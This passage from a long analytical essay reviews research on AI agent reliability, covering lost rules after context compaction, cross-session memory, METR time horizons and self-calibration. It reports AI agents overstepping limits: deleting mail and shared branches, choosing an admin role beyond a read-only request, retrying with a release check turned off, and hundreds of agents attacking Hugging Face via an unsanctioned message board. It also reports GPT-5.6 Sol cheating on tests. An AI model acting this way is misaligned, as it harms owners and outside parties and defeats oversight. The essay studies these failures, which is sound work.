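The same researchers then measured how often summaries keep standing rules in general. They wrote fifteen rules, such as to ask before acting or to withhold certain information, and inserted them into 150 histories of about 100,000 tokens each, taken from chats, tool use and web research. On average, the compaction methods they tested retained 17% of the rules. For GPT-5.4-mini, the one proprietary model in the main comparison, retention ranged from 6.7% to 98% depending on the setting.

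The chat histories make the problem look worse than it is, because each combines about 128 separate conversations, and a model might reasonably treat an instruction from the first as obsolete by the last. But the loss also appeared in histories that each covered one continuous task. There, no method kept more than 28.6% of the 126 constraints, which people had written into real software issues.

In Wang and colleagues' tool-use setting, retention reached about 90% when histories were only 10,000 tokens long. Rules stated near the end of a history generally survived more often than rules stated at the start. Prefacing a rule with "This is an important constraint" raised retention with one summariser from 24% to 38%, but most rules were still lost.

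Most of the models in that study were small. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested frontier models on tasks that run for hours: replicating research papers, rebuilding a program from scratch, and training a small model. They forced compaction at thresholds between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 compacted about 15 times per run at the lowest threshold and twice at the highest.

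Scores barely changed for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, whose context windows hold about a million tokens. But GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a smaller window, scored 0.38 on paper replication at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 from 260,000 tokens upwards. Salle and colleagues attribute the stable scores to tasks in which the objective never changes and the agent's work is on disk, so the agent can recover most of what a summary discards by rereading its files.

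In the program-rebuilding task, agents' summaries often left out the three rules they had been given, which were not to copy the original program, not to use the internet, and to write an original implementation. The summarising prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist, but the first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Part of that rise probably reflects the mix of models, because the models that summarised most often also omitted the most rules. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary, compared with 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6.

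Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions in which users had given 269 constraints before a compaction. The summaries kept 81% of them, far more than in the tests by Wang and colleagues. They dropped 6% of the requirements describing what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. These figures rely on labels from a language model. A second model's labels put the overall loss at 24.5% instead of 19%, but showed the same contrast.

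Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary includes what it needs to continue the task but can leave out rules, which it needs only to continue the task correctly. This would explain why a benchmark score can stay flat while the rules disappear. An owner who checks only whether the work got done would not notice that the rules were missing.

### Whether agents then break the rules

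A missing rule does harm only if the agent goes on to break it. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, designed an experiment around that step. Each session states a policy, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, continues with harmless work until the history is long enough to compact, and then requests something the policy forbids. A program checks the agent's final tool call for the forbidden effect, so no one has to interpret what the agent meant. Chen's measure is the increase in violations that compaction alone causes:

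decay = *v*(summary, request) − *v*(full history, request),

where *v* is the probability that the agent does the forbidden thing.

The main experiment used seven models, nine tasks and 1,323 sessions across seven conditions. No model broke the policy when it was in full view. After one compaction, the violation rate was 30%, ranging from zero for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5. Each model's figure is based on only 27 sessions, so the ranking of models is uncertain. But in a larger run with five of the models, the violation rate rose by an average of 37 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 31 to 43.

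The violation rate was 0% when the policy survived the summary and 38% when it did not. Those figures include some histories that Chen had deliberately tampered with, but a recheck of 81 compaction sessions by three separate judges gave almost the same split, 0% and 40%. Agents whose summaries had dropped the policy therefore behaved much like agents that had never been given one, which did the forbidden thing 47% of the time.

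Two further tests on a few models support this reading. In the first, GLM-5.1 obeyed the policy in an uncompacted history of 5,900 tokens, broke it 60% of the time when Chen removed it from a summary, and obeyed it again when he put it back. That history is short by current standards, so the test does not show that models obey a rule buried in half a million tokens. In the second, GLM-5.1's violation rate rose to 53% when it worked from a summary by DeepSeek-V4, so its good record came from the summaries it wrote itself.

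Compaction mainly affected rules specific to an organisation. It raised violations by 50 points for five ordinary office policies, such as a $100 spending limit or a requirement to write only in English, but by only 6 points for four safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Models refuse many requests that would break the safety norms because of their training, and compaction does not change the weights. Someone who tests an agent only on obviously dangerous requests would therefore conclude that compaction is nearly harmless, but the mailbox owner's rule is the same kind of rule as the office policies, for which violations rose most.

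Chen's 30% should not be read as a rate for ordinary use, because the summaries had a tight word limit and every session ended with a request for what the policy forbade. When Chen relaxed the limit from 15 words to 300, the share of policies that survived rose from 23% to 88%, and violations fell from 28% to 7%.

Salle and colleagues looked for the same effect in runs and sessions where nobody had arranged such a request. In the program-rebuilding runs, they counted how often an agent broke each rule between one compaction and the next, excluding runs in which the agent had broken a rule before the first compaction. In the real sessions, they counted only constraints that became relevant again. The table compares their results with those of the two staged experiments.

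| Setting | Broken when the summary kept the rule | Broken when the summary dropped it |
|---|---|---|
| Office policies (Chen, rechecked sessions) | 0 of 18 (0%) | 25 of 63 (40%) |
| Inbox (Wang and colleagues) | 2 of 25 (8%) | 28 of 75 (37%) |
| Rebuilding a program (Salle and colleagues) | 3 of 1,040 (0.3%) | 23 of 3,940 (0.6%) |
| Real coding sessions (Salle and colleagues) | 26 of 137 (19%) | 7 of 24 (29%) |

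In both unstaged settings, agents broke dropped rules more often than retained ones, but the differences could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.33 and *p* = 0.28), and Salle and colleagues do not claim that dropping a rule causes violations. Half of the dropped constraints in the real sessions never became relevant again. The staged experiments measure what happens when a rule is missing at the moment it is needed, and the unstaged settings suggest that agents lose rules much more often than they need the lost ones. This is less reassuring for a mail agent clearing an inbox, which could break a rule against deletion at nearly every message.

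The left-hand column of the table may be the more worrying one, because better summaries would have prevented few of the agents' violations. Of the 33 constraints that agents broke in the real sessions, 26 were still in the summary. Claude Opus 4.6 broke a rule in 12 of its program-rebuilding runs, and in 10 of those it did so before any compaction.

### Memory from one session to the next

When a session ends, the agent loses its context window and keeps only files and stored notes. *Momento* (2026) points out that many agent benchmarks cover a single session and so never test what carries over. Several studies from 2026 do test this, and they distinguish recalling a fact from acting on it. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) gives the example of an agent that can state its user's pollen allergy when asked but ignores it when planning a spring outing.

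Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, built tasks that an agent could complete only by using something from an earlier session, such as a refund amount already agreed with a customer. Agents without memory completed none of the tasks, while agents with memory completed between 55% and 100% of the simplest ones, depending on the subject and how the memory was designed. This shows that stored notes help, at least with facts.

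Agents had more trouble with facts that had changed. One common design, which searches the notes for passages similar to the current task, returned old and new values together without marking which was current. In 55 cases the agent was shown the correct new value, and it used that value in 30 (55%). Designs that overwrite the old value did better, and so did having a model rewrite a running summary after each session, even though summaries handle rules badly. Most of the runs used gpt-4.1-mini, a small and fairly old model, but a brief check with the much newer Claude Sonnet 5 reproduced the pattern. The work is a preprint by two independent researchers.

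Corrections are a harder case, because the agent has to change how it behaves. *Decision Context* (2026), from November, describes how an agent usually improves during a session as its user corrects it, but needs the same corrections again in the next one. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how much of this problem comes from missing information. They searched 32 very long transcripts of coding agents for cases where an agent had gone against a user's correction, and turned some of those cases into 19 new tasks with 29 checks. Six models then did the tasks with different kinds of help.

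| What the agent had | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
| No record of earlier corrections | 31.6% |
| A memory store that it searched | 42.5% |
| All the rules in the prompt | 55.0% |
| Only the relevant rules in the prompt | 54.0% |
| Relevant rules, plus checks while it worked | 70.1% |

Zhou and colleagues report that an agent shown every rule still broke 45% of them, and removing the irrelevant rules did not help. Agents would often acknowledge a correction, or repeat the rule in a plan, and then deliver work that ignored it. The largest improvement over simply showing the rules came from checks that compared the work with the rule and sent the work back for revision. Their full system learns such rules and checks from conversation. On one benchmark with simulated users, it cut GPT-5.6 Sol's violation rate to 39%, from 93% with an ordinary memory store.

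Agents show a similar partial gain when they learn from failed tasks. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) took 185 tasks that an agent had previously got wrong, let it write itself lessons, and gave it each task three more times. The share of tasks it solved all three times rose from 9.7% to 18.9%, so it still failed at least once on about four in five.

At the end of Yue's case, the agent told her that it had saved her instruction to its memory as a hard rule and that the incident would not happen again. Saving the rule was an improvement, but in tests such notes have fallen well short of what the agent promised.

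### Whether memory has to be internal

An agent that forgets everything between sessions may still have a real memory in the notes that a program pastes into its prompt. *The Extended Mind* (1998), by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, makes a similar argument about people. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook that he always carries. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and goes to 53rd Street. Inga, who has an ordinary memory, recalls the address and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers held that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what Inga's memory does for her.

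The conditions that Clark and Chalmers attached to the example of Otto's notebook are useful to an owner deciding how far to trust an agent. Otto always has the notebook with him, he can readily get at its contents when they matter, and he accepts what he reads there without further question. A rule that meets comparable conditions should be good enough for an agent, wherever it is stored. The owner doesn't need to settle whether the notebook is literally part of Otto's mind, which philosophers still dispute.

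A harness can satisfy the first two. The simplest way is to put the rule in the system message, a block of instructions that the harness sends ahead of the conversation with every request. Chen tested three models on the five office policies and found no increase in violations after compaction when the policy was in a system message that the harness preserved. Violations rose by 50 points when the same policy was an ordinary user instruction, 45 when it was an entry in the agent's memory, and 33 when it arrived in a tool's output.

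The other method, which Chen calls pinning, is to copy the rule back into the prompt after each summary. It took about 47 tokens and eliminated violations in all seven models. The agents still completed 99% of permitted actions with the rule pinned, compared with 90% when it was only part of the full history.

Pinning requires someone to identify the rule, and Wang and colleagues automated this step. A small model reads each user message as it arrives, picks out anything that looks like a standing rule, and adds it to a register that the harness attaches to every summary. The register held 90% to 95% of the rules in the three settings. They measured compliance with two-option questions, on which guessing would score about 50%. Compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%.

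The loss of an explicit rule during compaction is therefore largely an engineering fault. Whether the same model keeps or breaks the rule depends on what the harness does, and the known repairs need few resources and no retraining. Premise 1 is well supported for rules that a user types into a long conversation and leaves to the default summary. It is much weaker for rules in a preserved system message or a register, though it is not yet refuted there. Chen found no violations in 189 pinned sessions, 27 for each model, but this is compatible with a true violation rate of about 1.6%. Most of those sessions also included only one compaction, while a long task might need dozens.

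### What the repairs leave unsolved

These repairs work only on rules that somebody has stated. Chen says that pinning needs a rule the harness can quote, and leaves implicit constraints out of scope. If the mailbox owner never writes to clients at weekends but has never stated this as a rule, the harness has no rule to pin. The register built by Wang and colleagues reads only user messages, so it would miss a policy the agent found in a company document halfway through the task.

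Rules also expire. "Do not delete anything until I confirm" should stop applying once the owner confirms, though the owner may confirm only for newsletters. A register that never removed rules would keep blocking actions the owner has since allowed, while one that removed them too readily would bring back the original problem. The system that Zhou and colleagues built records each rule's scope and exceptions and removes the rule only when the user takes it back. But deciding what a correction covers also requires judgement, and the system leaves a rule inactive when its meaning stays unclear.

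Agents are worst at meeting the last of Otto's conditions, which is that he acts on what his notebook says. In the inbox experiment, Wang and colleagues also tried restating the rule in the first message after compaction, using the same summaries and mailbox. The number of sessions with unauthorised deletions fell from 30 in 100 to 13. In those 13, the agent deleted mail even though the instruction not to act was in its context, possibly because the summary still described deletion as the job.

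Mishra and Mishra observed the same behaviour by accident. In the sessions meant only to establish a fact, such as the size of an agreed refund, the user told the agent not to act on it yet, but in early trials some agents issued the refund anyway. Those sessions were short and the user had just given the instruction, so a better memory would not have helped. A refund tool that waits for a person's approval would have stopped the payment whatever the agent remembered.

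## Whether agents judge well where instructions run out

Even an agent that remembered every instruction would meet situations that none of them covered. Anthropic described one in August 2026, from its own staff's use of Claude Code. Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive. When that failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. The auto mode classifier blocked this, and the harness prompted the user to decide what to do next.

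Claude was able to finish the job, since it found another way to make the file available and knew how to use it. It may not have disobeyed anyone either, because Anthropic's account mentions no rule against publishing. Its mistake was to substitute a public site for an internal drive. Both store a file and produce a link to it, but most new employees would see without being told that they differ in who else can read the file, and that this is probably why someone chose the drive for an internal report.

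It would have been fine for Claude to try again later, save the report in another internal folder, or leave it where it was and tell the user that the upload had failed. A reasonable test of any substitute is whether the owner would have agreed to it if asked beforehand, and how much harm would follow if the agent were wrong about that. Someone can move a report out of the wrong internal folder in a minute, but a report on a public site may be copied before anyone takes it down, so an agent that can't tell whether publication is acceptable should ask.

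Agents can also ask too often. An agent that works overnight and stops to ask about every failed upload will get little done by morning, so good judgement includes knowing which doubts are worth an interruption. The DelegationBench results suggest that models do this worse in practice than in theory.

### Overreach, mistakes and disobedience

The other two blocked actions Anthropic reported are harder to classify. In one, during a long session, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods, the units that run software on a computer cluster. It had also queued deletions that would have taken down hundreds of processors in the middle of training jobs. Anthropic's short summary leaves out what the user had asked for and whose jobs Claude thought they were, so it is hard to tell whether this was poor judgement. If Claude thought the jobs were abandoned, its first error was factual,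 but stopping that much work without checking would also be poor judgement.

In the other case, a user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. The role would have let its holder read the bills, but it went far beyond the read-only limit the user had explicitly set.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier engineering post, distinguishes two kinds of error. An overeager agent understands the user's goal but takes more initiative than the user would approve. An agent that makes an honest mistake misjudges how far the effects of its action reach, for instance by mistaking a shared resource for a test copy. The post gives examples adapted from Anthropic's log of its agents' misbehaviour.

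| Situation | What the agent did | Why it was a problem |
|---|---|---|
| A user asked it to "clean up old branches" of a code project | Issued a deletion covering branches on the shared server | The user may have meant only the copies on one computer |
| A user said "cancel my job" | Chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it | The job could have belonged to someone else |
| A login failed partway through a task | Looked for other credentials it could use | Those credentials may have been meant for a different task |
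| A check failed before a software release | Tried again with the check turned off | The release could have affected systems that other people share |

In the first two rows, the request was ambiguous and the agent guessed what it meant. In the last two, the agent treated an obstacle as something to get around. A failed login or check is often just a nuisance, but it can also mean that the organisation doesn't allow the action, and much of the judgement in office work consists of telling which is the case.

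A second model that checks the first one's actions makes some of the same mistakes about what the user has authorised. Anthropic collected a small sample of 52 real overeager actions that employees had refused or that it had flagged afterwards. The version of the classifier described in that post let 17% of them through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

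These examples illustrate overreach but don't establish how common it is. Anthropic came closer to measuring a rate by having a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. The model rated how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested it. Among sessions in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained an action that the user had not explicitly requested and that did harm on the level of deleting rows from a production database. In auto mode the figure was 2.4%. The rate across all sessions is presumably much lower, since these had been flagged, but serious unrequested harm does occur in ordinary use.

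### How errors add up over a long task

An agent that rarely makes a bad choice can still be likely to fail at a long task, because it has many chances to make one. Suppose a task has 100 steps, each step succeeds 99% of the time independently of the others, and a single failure ruins the task. The chance of success is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Raising the success rate of each step to 99.9%, a change that would be barely noticeable at any single step, raises the chance of completing the task to about 90%.

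Few real tasks divide into equal steps, so researchers measure reliability against the length of the whole task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page maintained by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reports each agent's time horizon, the task length at which the agent is predicted to succeed 50% or 80% of the time. METR measures length by how long skilled people take, and most of its tasks are in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. A 16-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent can safely run unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

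The simplest model of how success falls with length comes from Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*. It assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work that the task contains. If that failure rate is *λ*, the probability *S* of having got through *t* minutes without failing shrinks at the rate *λS*, which gives

*S*(*t*) = e^(−*λt*).

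To find the horizon *T* for a success rate *p*, set *S*(*T*) equal to *p*. This gives *T* = −ln(*p*)/*λ*. Dividing by the same expression for a success rate of 50% removes *λ*:

*T*(*p*) / *T*(50%) = ln(*p*) / ln(0.5).

The 80% horizon is therefore 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is 0.0145 times as long. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 5.2 hours, and 99% of the time on tasks of about 14 minutes.

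Under this model, an agent that can do a day's work can't necessarily do two days' work, because doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. Ord found that the model fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve, which has an extra parameter. He took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

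### What the measured horizons imply

METR's figures for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it added in May 2026, don't fit a constant failure rate. The model's 80% horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes. Its 50% horizon is given only as at least 16 hours, because METR considers measurements above that unreliable with that set of tasks. The 80% horizon was therefore at most 0.19 times the 50% horizon, whereas a constant failure rate would make it 0.32 times. On tasks of a few hours, the agent failed more often than its 50% horizon would suggest.

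Ord had by then withdrawn his hypothesis. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, a post from February 2026, accepted a new analysis of the same data that used a slightly more general curve,

*S*(*t*) = e^(−(*t*/*s*)^*k*).

Here *s* sets the scale and *k* the shape. If *k* is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if *k* is below 1, it falls as tasks get longer. The analysis estimated *k* to be below 1 for every model, with most near 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. So agents should succeed more often on very long tasks than the constant-rate model predicts, and less often on short ones. An owner who wants an agent to succeed 99% of the time would have to give it even shorter tasks than that model suggests.

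The table shows how much the choice of curve matters. The first row starts from a 50% horizon of exactly 16 hours. The other two curves also pass through the measured 80% horizon.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 5 h 9 min | 14 min |
| METR's type of curve (log-logistic) | 3 h 6 min | about 4 min |
| Ord's revised curve (Weibull) | 3 h 6 min | about 2 min |

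If the true 50% horizon is longer than 16 hours, the last two figures in the right-hand column would be even shorter. Those figures are also estimates, not measurements. Ord reports that fitting log-logistic and Weibull curves to METR's data gave 99% horizons that differed by a factor of 20, and that the data gave little reason to prefer either curve. He calls horizons at that level "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks would distort the result.

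The human times behind all these horizons are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis from November, found that different assumptions barely changed how fast horizons double but did change the horizons themselves. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%. The trend is therefore more trustworthy than any model's exact horizon, but an owner needs that horizon to decide what to delegate today.

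### Whether the risk falls as a task goes on

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that Ord's revised curve can't establish that an agent's risk of failure falls as it works, though it seems to. The curve compares different tasks of different lengths, and the long tasks that agents still complete may be the easier ones. If the risk did fall as an agent worked, an owner could watch the first hour and then leave.

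Suppose, for example, that half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and half have a half-life of eight hours, and that the failure rate is constant within each task. Agents then complete about 71% of one-hour tasks. If every task had the same constant failure rate, that result would imply 6% at eight hours, but in this example agents complete 25%, nearly all of them tasks of the easier kind. The failure rate therefore appears to fall as tasks get longer, even though it is constant within each one.

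Zhao's remedy is to run each task more than once. If the failure rate is constant within each task, two attempts at a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one attempt at an equally difficult two-hour task. So the share of one-hour tasks that an agent completes twice in a row should equal the share of two-hour tasks that it completes in a single attempt. A larger share of double successes would suggest that risk rises during a task, and a smaller share would suggest that it falls.

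In the older of METR's two data releases, the results for all five frontier models were evidence against a constant or falling risk. In the newer release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. Zhao lists several assumptions that can't be checked with the data, and the same pattern could arise if human time is only a loose measure of how difficult a task is for a model. Whether the risk rises or falls during a task is therefore unsettled, so nobody can justify leaving an agent unsupervised in the later hours by saying that the dangerous part is over.

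### Consistency

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent fails at the same tasks each time. A 50% rate could mean that it always succeeds at half the tasks, or that it has an even chance of succeeding at each one. METR finds that in repeated runs on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

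If the agent succeeded half the time on average on the third of tasks with varying results, it would complete a randomly chosen task twice in a row at least 42% of the time, compared with 25% if each run were an independent coin toss. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Nguyen and Fithian, which found that all of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases. Independent runs would have agreed in about 60%. A separate analysis by Merlet Echavarría measured the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding in all four of four runs. This was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon, which requires only one run to succeed. If agents failed at a constant rate throughout a task, it would have been four times shorter.

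These results are mildly good news for an owner who gives an agent the same job every week. A few successes at that job are better evidence than the agent's average score, because agents tend to get the same result each time they try a task. But this also means an agent that fails a task will often fail it again. This consistency doesn't help with a task the agent hasn't tried, since the owner can't tell in advance whether it is in the third that the agent always completes.

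An agent that succeeds consistently may not exercise judgement consistently. It could complete a report correctly ten times but handle a failed upload differently each time. Testing this would require putting the agent in the same awkward situation repeatedly and recording whether it asked, waited or went ahead.

### Work without an answer key

METR's older tasks had clear instructions and criteria that a program could check, so they mostly tested what agents can do when the instructions cover the situation. METR says that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people assess the whole result instead of applying an automatic test.

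OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026 edition) gives figures from the company's own research work, which is less tidy. It estimates that agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. At a constant failure rate, doubling the task length would have cut success from 46% to 21% (46% squared), a larger drop than the estimates show. But agents that still failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks look much less capable than a 50% horizon of 16 hours would suggest.

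The comparison is rough, because OpenAI's and METR's estimates cover different models and tasks, and OpenAI counts a task only if the agent needed no help. In his essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam still argues that such figures show that benchmark horizons are badly misleading about real work, and that the gap between the two is growing. He is right that the METR horizon should not be read as the length of real job an owner can hand over to an agent. It is less clear that the gap must keep growing, since OpenAI's success rates roughly doubled in seven months.

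The type of work mattered as much as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, agents still had trouble with research judgement and planning experiments, and often needed close supervision because work that appeared finished contained mistakes.

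METR has since begun to test open-ended work directly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, presents METR's newest results, and its full title adds that capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, reports that the update includes much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. In one of these, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

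One explanation is how developers train models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works well where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. It is harder to apply to decisions that nobody can evaluate quickly, such as which research direction to choose. It is also hard for a program to check whether an owner would have objected to a shortcut, so progress on coding benchmarks may not improve an agent's judgement about shortcuts.

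Designing a good test is a different skill from recognising that a report shouldn't be public. A model could have poor taste in research but still handle other people's files carefully. METR's new results are therefore better evidence about agents in research roles than about whether a mail agent will overstep.

### Failing a task and doing harm

In the formula for when review is worthwhile, *q* is the probability of a harmful error. An agent's failure rate is the wrong value for *q* because most failures do little damage. A program that doesn't run wastes some time and money but leaves the owner roughly where they started. An agent that failed at 20% of its tasks but always stopped without doing damage could be safer than one that failed at 2% and sometimes deleted things.

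An agent can also do harm by completing its task. If Claude had published the report after the upload failed, an automatic check for a working link would have recorded a success. Stopping would have failed the task but hurt nobody. A more capable agent may be more dangerous because it can find a way around obstacles that would have stopped a weaker one.

METR's tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol show that this problem already affects capability measurements. METR (2026) defined cheating as exploiting faults in the test, or using strategies the task disallowed, instead of solving the task as intended. It detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol at a higher rate than by any other public model it had tested on the same harness. In one task, the model obtained hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating attempts.

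The cheating took place inside a test and harmed no one. METR also believes that the wording of its prompts can influence how often models cheat, so the rate might be different elsewhere. But OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post before publication, so there is little reason to suspect exaggeration. A model that will break a task's rules to improve its score lacks the restraint that owners rely on when they are away, even though it has the skill that time horizons measure.

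### When overreach reached other people

Some agents have acted beyond their authority on real systems. Anthropic's incident log includes an agent that deleted branches from a shared server after misinterpreting an instruction, one that uploaded an engineer's login token to a computing cluster, and one that tried to change the structure of a production database. The token's exposure was limited because it stayed inside the company. Anthropic attributes all three incidents to overeagerness.

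The Replit agent that deleted a production database did more damage, but it is a less useful example of poor judgement because its instructions covered the situation and it went against them. Summer Yue's agent, by contrast, may have lost its instruction before it began deleting mail. The owner finds data missing in each case, but a clearer rule would have helped in cases like Replit's, a better memory would have helped in Yue's, and neither would have helped the agent with the failed upload.

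The most serious case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an evaluation of their hacking abilities. They had no authority to attack an outside company. METR, which published its investigation that August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

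OpenAI afterwards paused part of its training for two weeks. It also reports that the documented time its researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, and rose faster after the company responded to the incident.

The test setup was partly at fault, because the isolation failed. The agents' assignment also called for hacking, unlike ordinary office work, so the incident can't be used to estimate how often agents make errors when they sort mail or write code. But hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to. They had a score to improve and access they should not have had, and Hugging Face had not agreed to be attacked.

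### Whether the fault lies in the judgement

Better instructions prevent errors, and owners should write them where they can foresee the problem, but they can't foresee every problem. Someone who builds or sells agents might blame most of these incidents on poor instructions. "Clean up old branches" is vague, and the user could have written "delete the branches on my laptop that I have already merged". But the person who asked for an upload would have had to foresee that it would fail and that the agent would consider a public site as an alternative. Owners need agents with discretion largely because they can't list every such possibility in advance.

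The reply is stronger when it concerns permissions, because an agent that can't reach a public site can't publish anything there, however badly it chooses. Anthropic's classifier is now designed never to approve sending code or secrets to outside parties, so a user who wants such a transfer has to leave auto mode or do it themselves. The classifier also checks whether a destination for code is public or private before the agent sends anything, since a command that is routine with a private destination can be a leak with a public one.

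Restrictions like these work by taking decisions away from the agent. An owner who relies on them has accepted that the agent doesn't reliably judge such cases, which is what premise 2 claims. Restrictions also can't cover everything, because the agent needs some access to be useful. A mail agent that is allowed to reply to clients can still reply at the wrong time or promise the wrong thing.

Training incentives probably also explain some of the behaviour. If training rewards a model for finishing a task and seldom penalises how it does so, the model will learn to treat obstacles as things to get past. METR's account of the Hugging Face attack, in which the agents were preoccupied with the scorer, is at least consistent with this. If so, developers could correct overreach by changing how they train models, but an owner has to use the model as it is.

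The most important reply is that newer models judge better. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, it said the model was "much less likely than recent models to take hard-to-reverse actions" or to act outside its boundaries, according to Business Today's *Anthropic introduces Claude Opus 5.5, its new lower cost AI model*. The claim is plausible, since Anthropic logs such incidents and has a commercial reason to reduce them.

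The claim also comes from the model's developer, and the outside evaluation that accompanied the release did not check it. Business Today notes that METR was among the outside testers, but METR (2026) examined how far Opus 5.5 might speed up AI research and says its summary does not assess the model's alignment properties. A new release also does not always bring improvement, as GPT-5.6 Sol's record on cheating shows.

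Even if the claim is accurate, "much less likely" doesn't tell an owner how often the agent oversteps when it has the chance, which the owner needs to know to decide whether to review its work. Suppose the new model makes harmful choices a quarter as often as the earlier one. If the earlier model made one in 50 tasks, the new one makes one in 200, and under the invented figures used earlier, review would no longer be worth its $20. If the earlier model made one in ten tasks, the new model's error rate would be 2.5%, and the agent would still lose money without review.

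## Whether an agent can tell when it is wrong

An agent that makes a harmful choice in one task out of 50 would be much less worrying if it stopped and asked on that task. Premise 3 is that agents don't do this reliably. To monitor itself, an agent must be able to notice its errors, match its confidence to its success rate, stop or ask at the right moment, and report truthfully.

An agent can have one of these abilities without another. The mail agent might notice that it has put a contract in the Newsletters folder and move it back, yet greatly overestimate how much of the inbox it has sorted correctly. It might know that it misfiles 30% of messages without knowing which ones. The models in DelegationBench asked less often while carrying out the task than they recognised they should. An agent whose context window shows that it never opened half the messages can still report that it read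 them all.

### Calibration and discrimination

An agent's confidence is calibrated if it succeeds at 80% of the tasks on which it is 80% confident, and likewise for every other figure. If *c* is the stated confidence and *Y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the condition is

Pr(*Y* = 1 | *c* = *p*) = *p*.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) applies this condition to single steps and explains why calibrated confidence in each step doesn't guarantee a calibrated forecast for the whole task. An agent that retries can recover from a failed step and still complete the task.

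Discrimination is an agent's ability to be less confident about its failures than its successes. It is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that the agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

An agent that succeeds at 70% of its tasks and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because it reports the same confidence for successes and failures. Its owner therefore can't use that confidence to choose which tasks to review. Another agent might report 99% confidence on each success and 95% on each failure. It is very badly calibrated, but its owner could catch every failure by reviewing every task with confidence below 97%.

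An agent's discrimination, its ability to tell its failures from its successes, determines how many failures go unflagged. Suppose an agent does 100 tasks, fails at 30, and flags 10 results as doubtful, of which 8 really are failures. Its flags are right 80% of the time, but 22 failures remain among the 90 results it did not flag, so 24% of the work it presented as sound is wrong. That is not much better than the 30% failure rate the owner would have faced with no flags.

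### What agents predict about their own work

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which require changes to about four files on average. An assessor running on the same model as the agent estimated the agent's chance of success before, during and after the work. The assessor could read the code but not run the tests.

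| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
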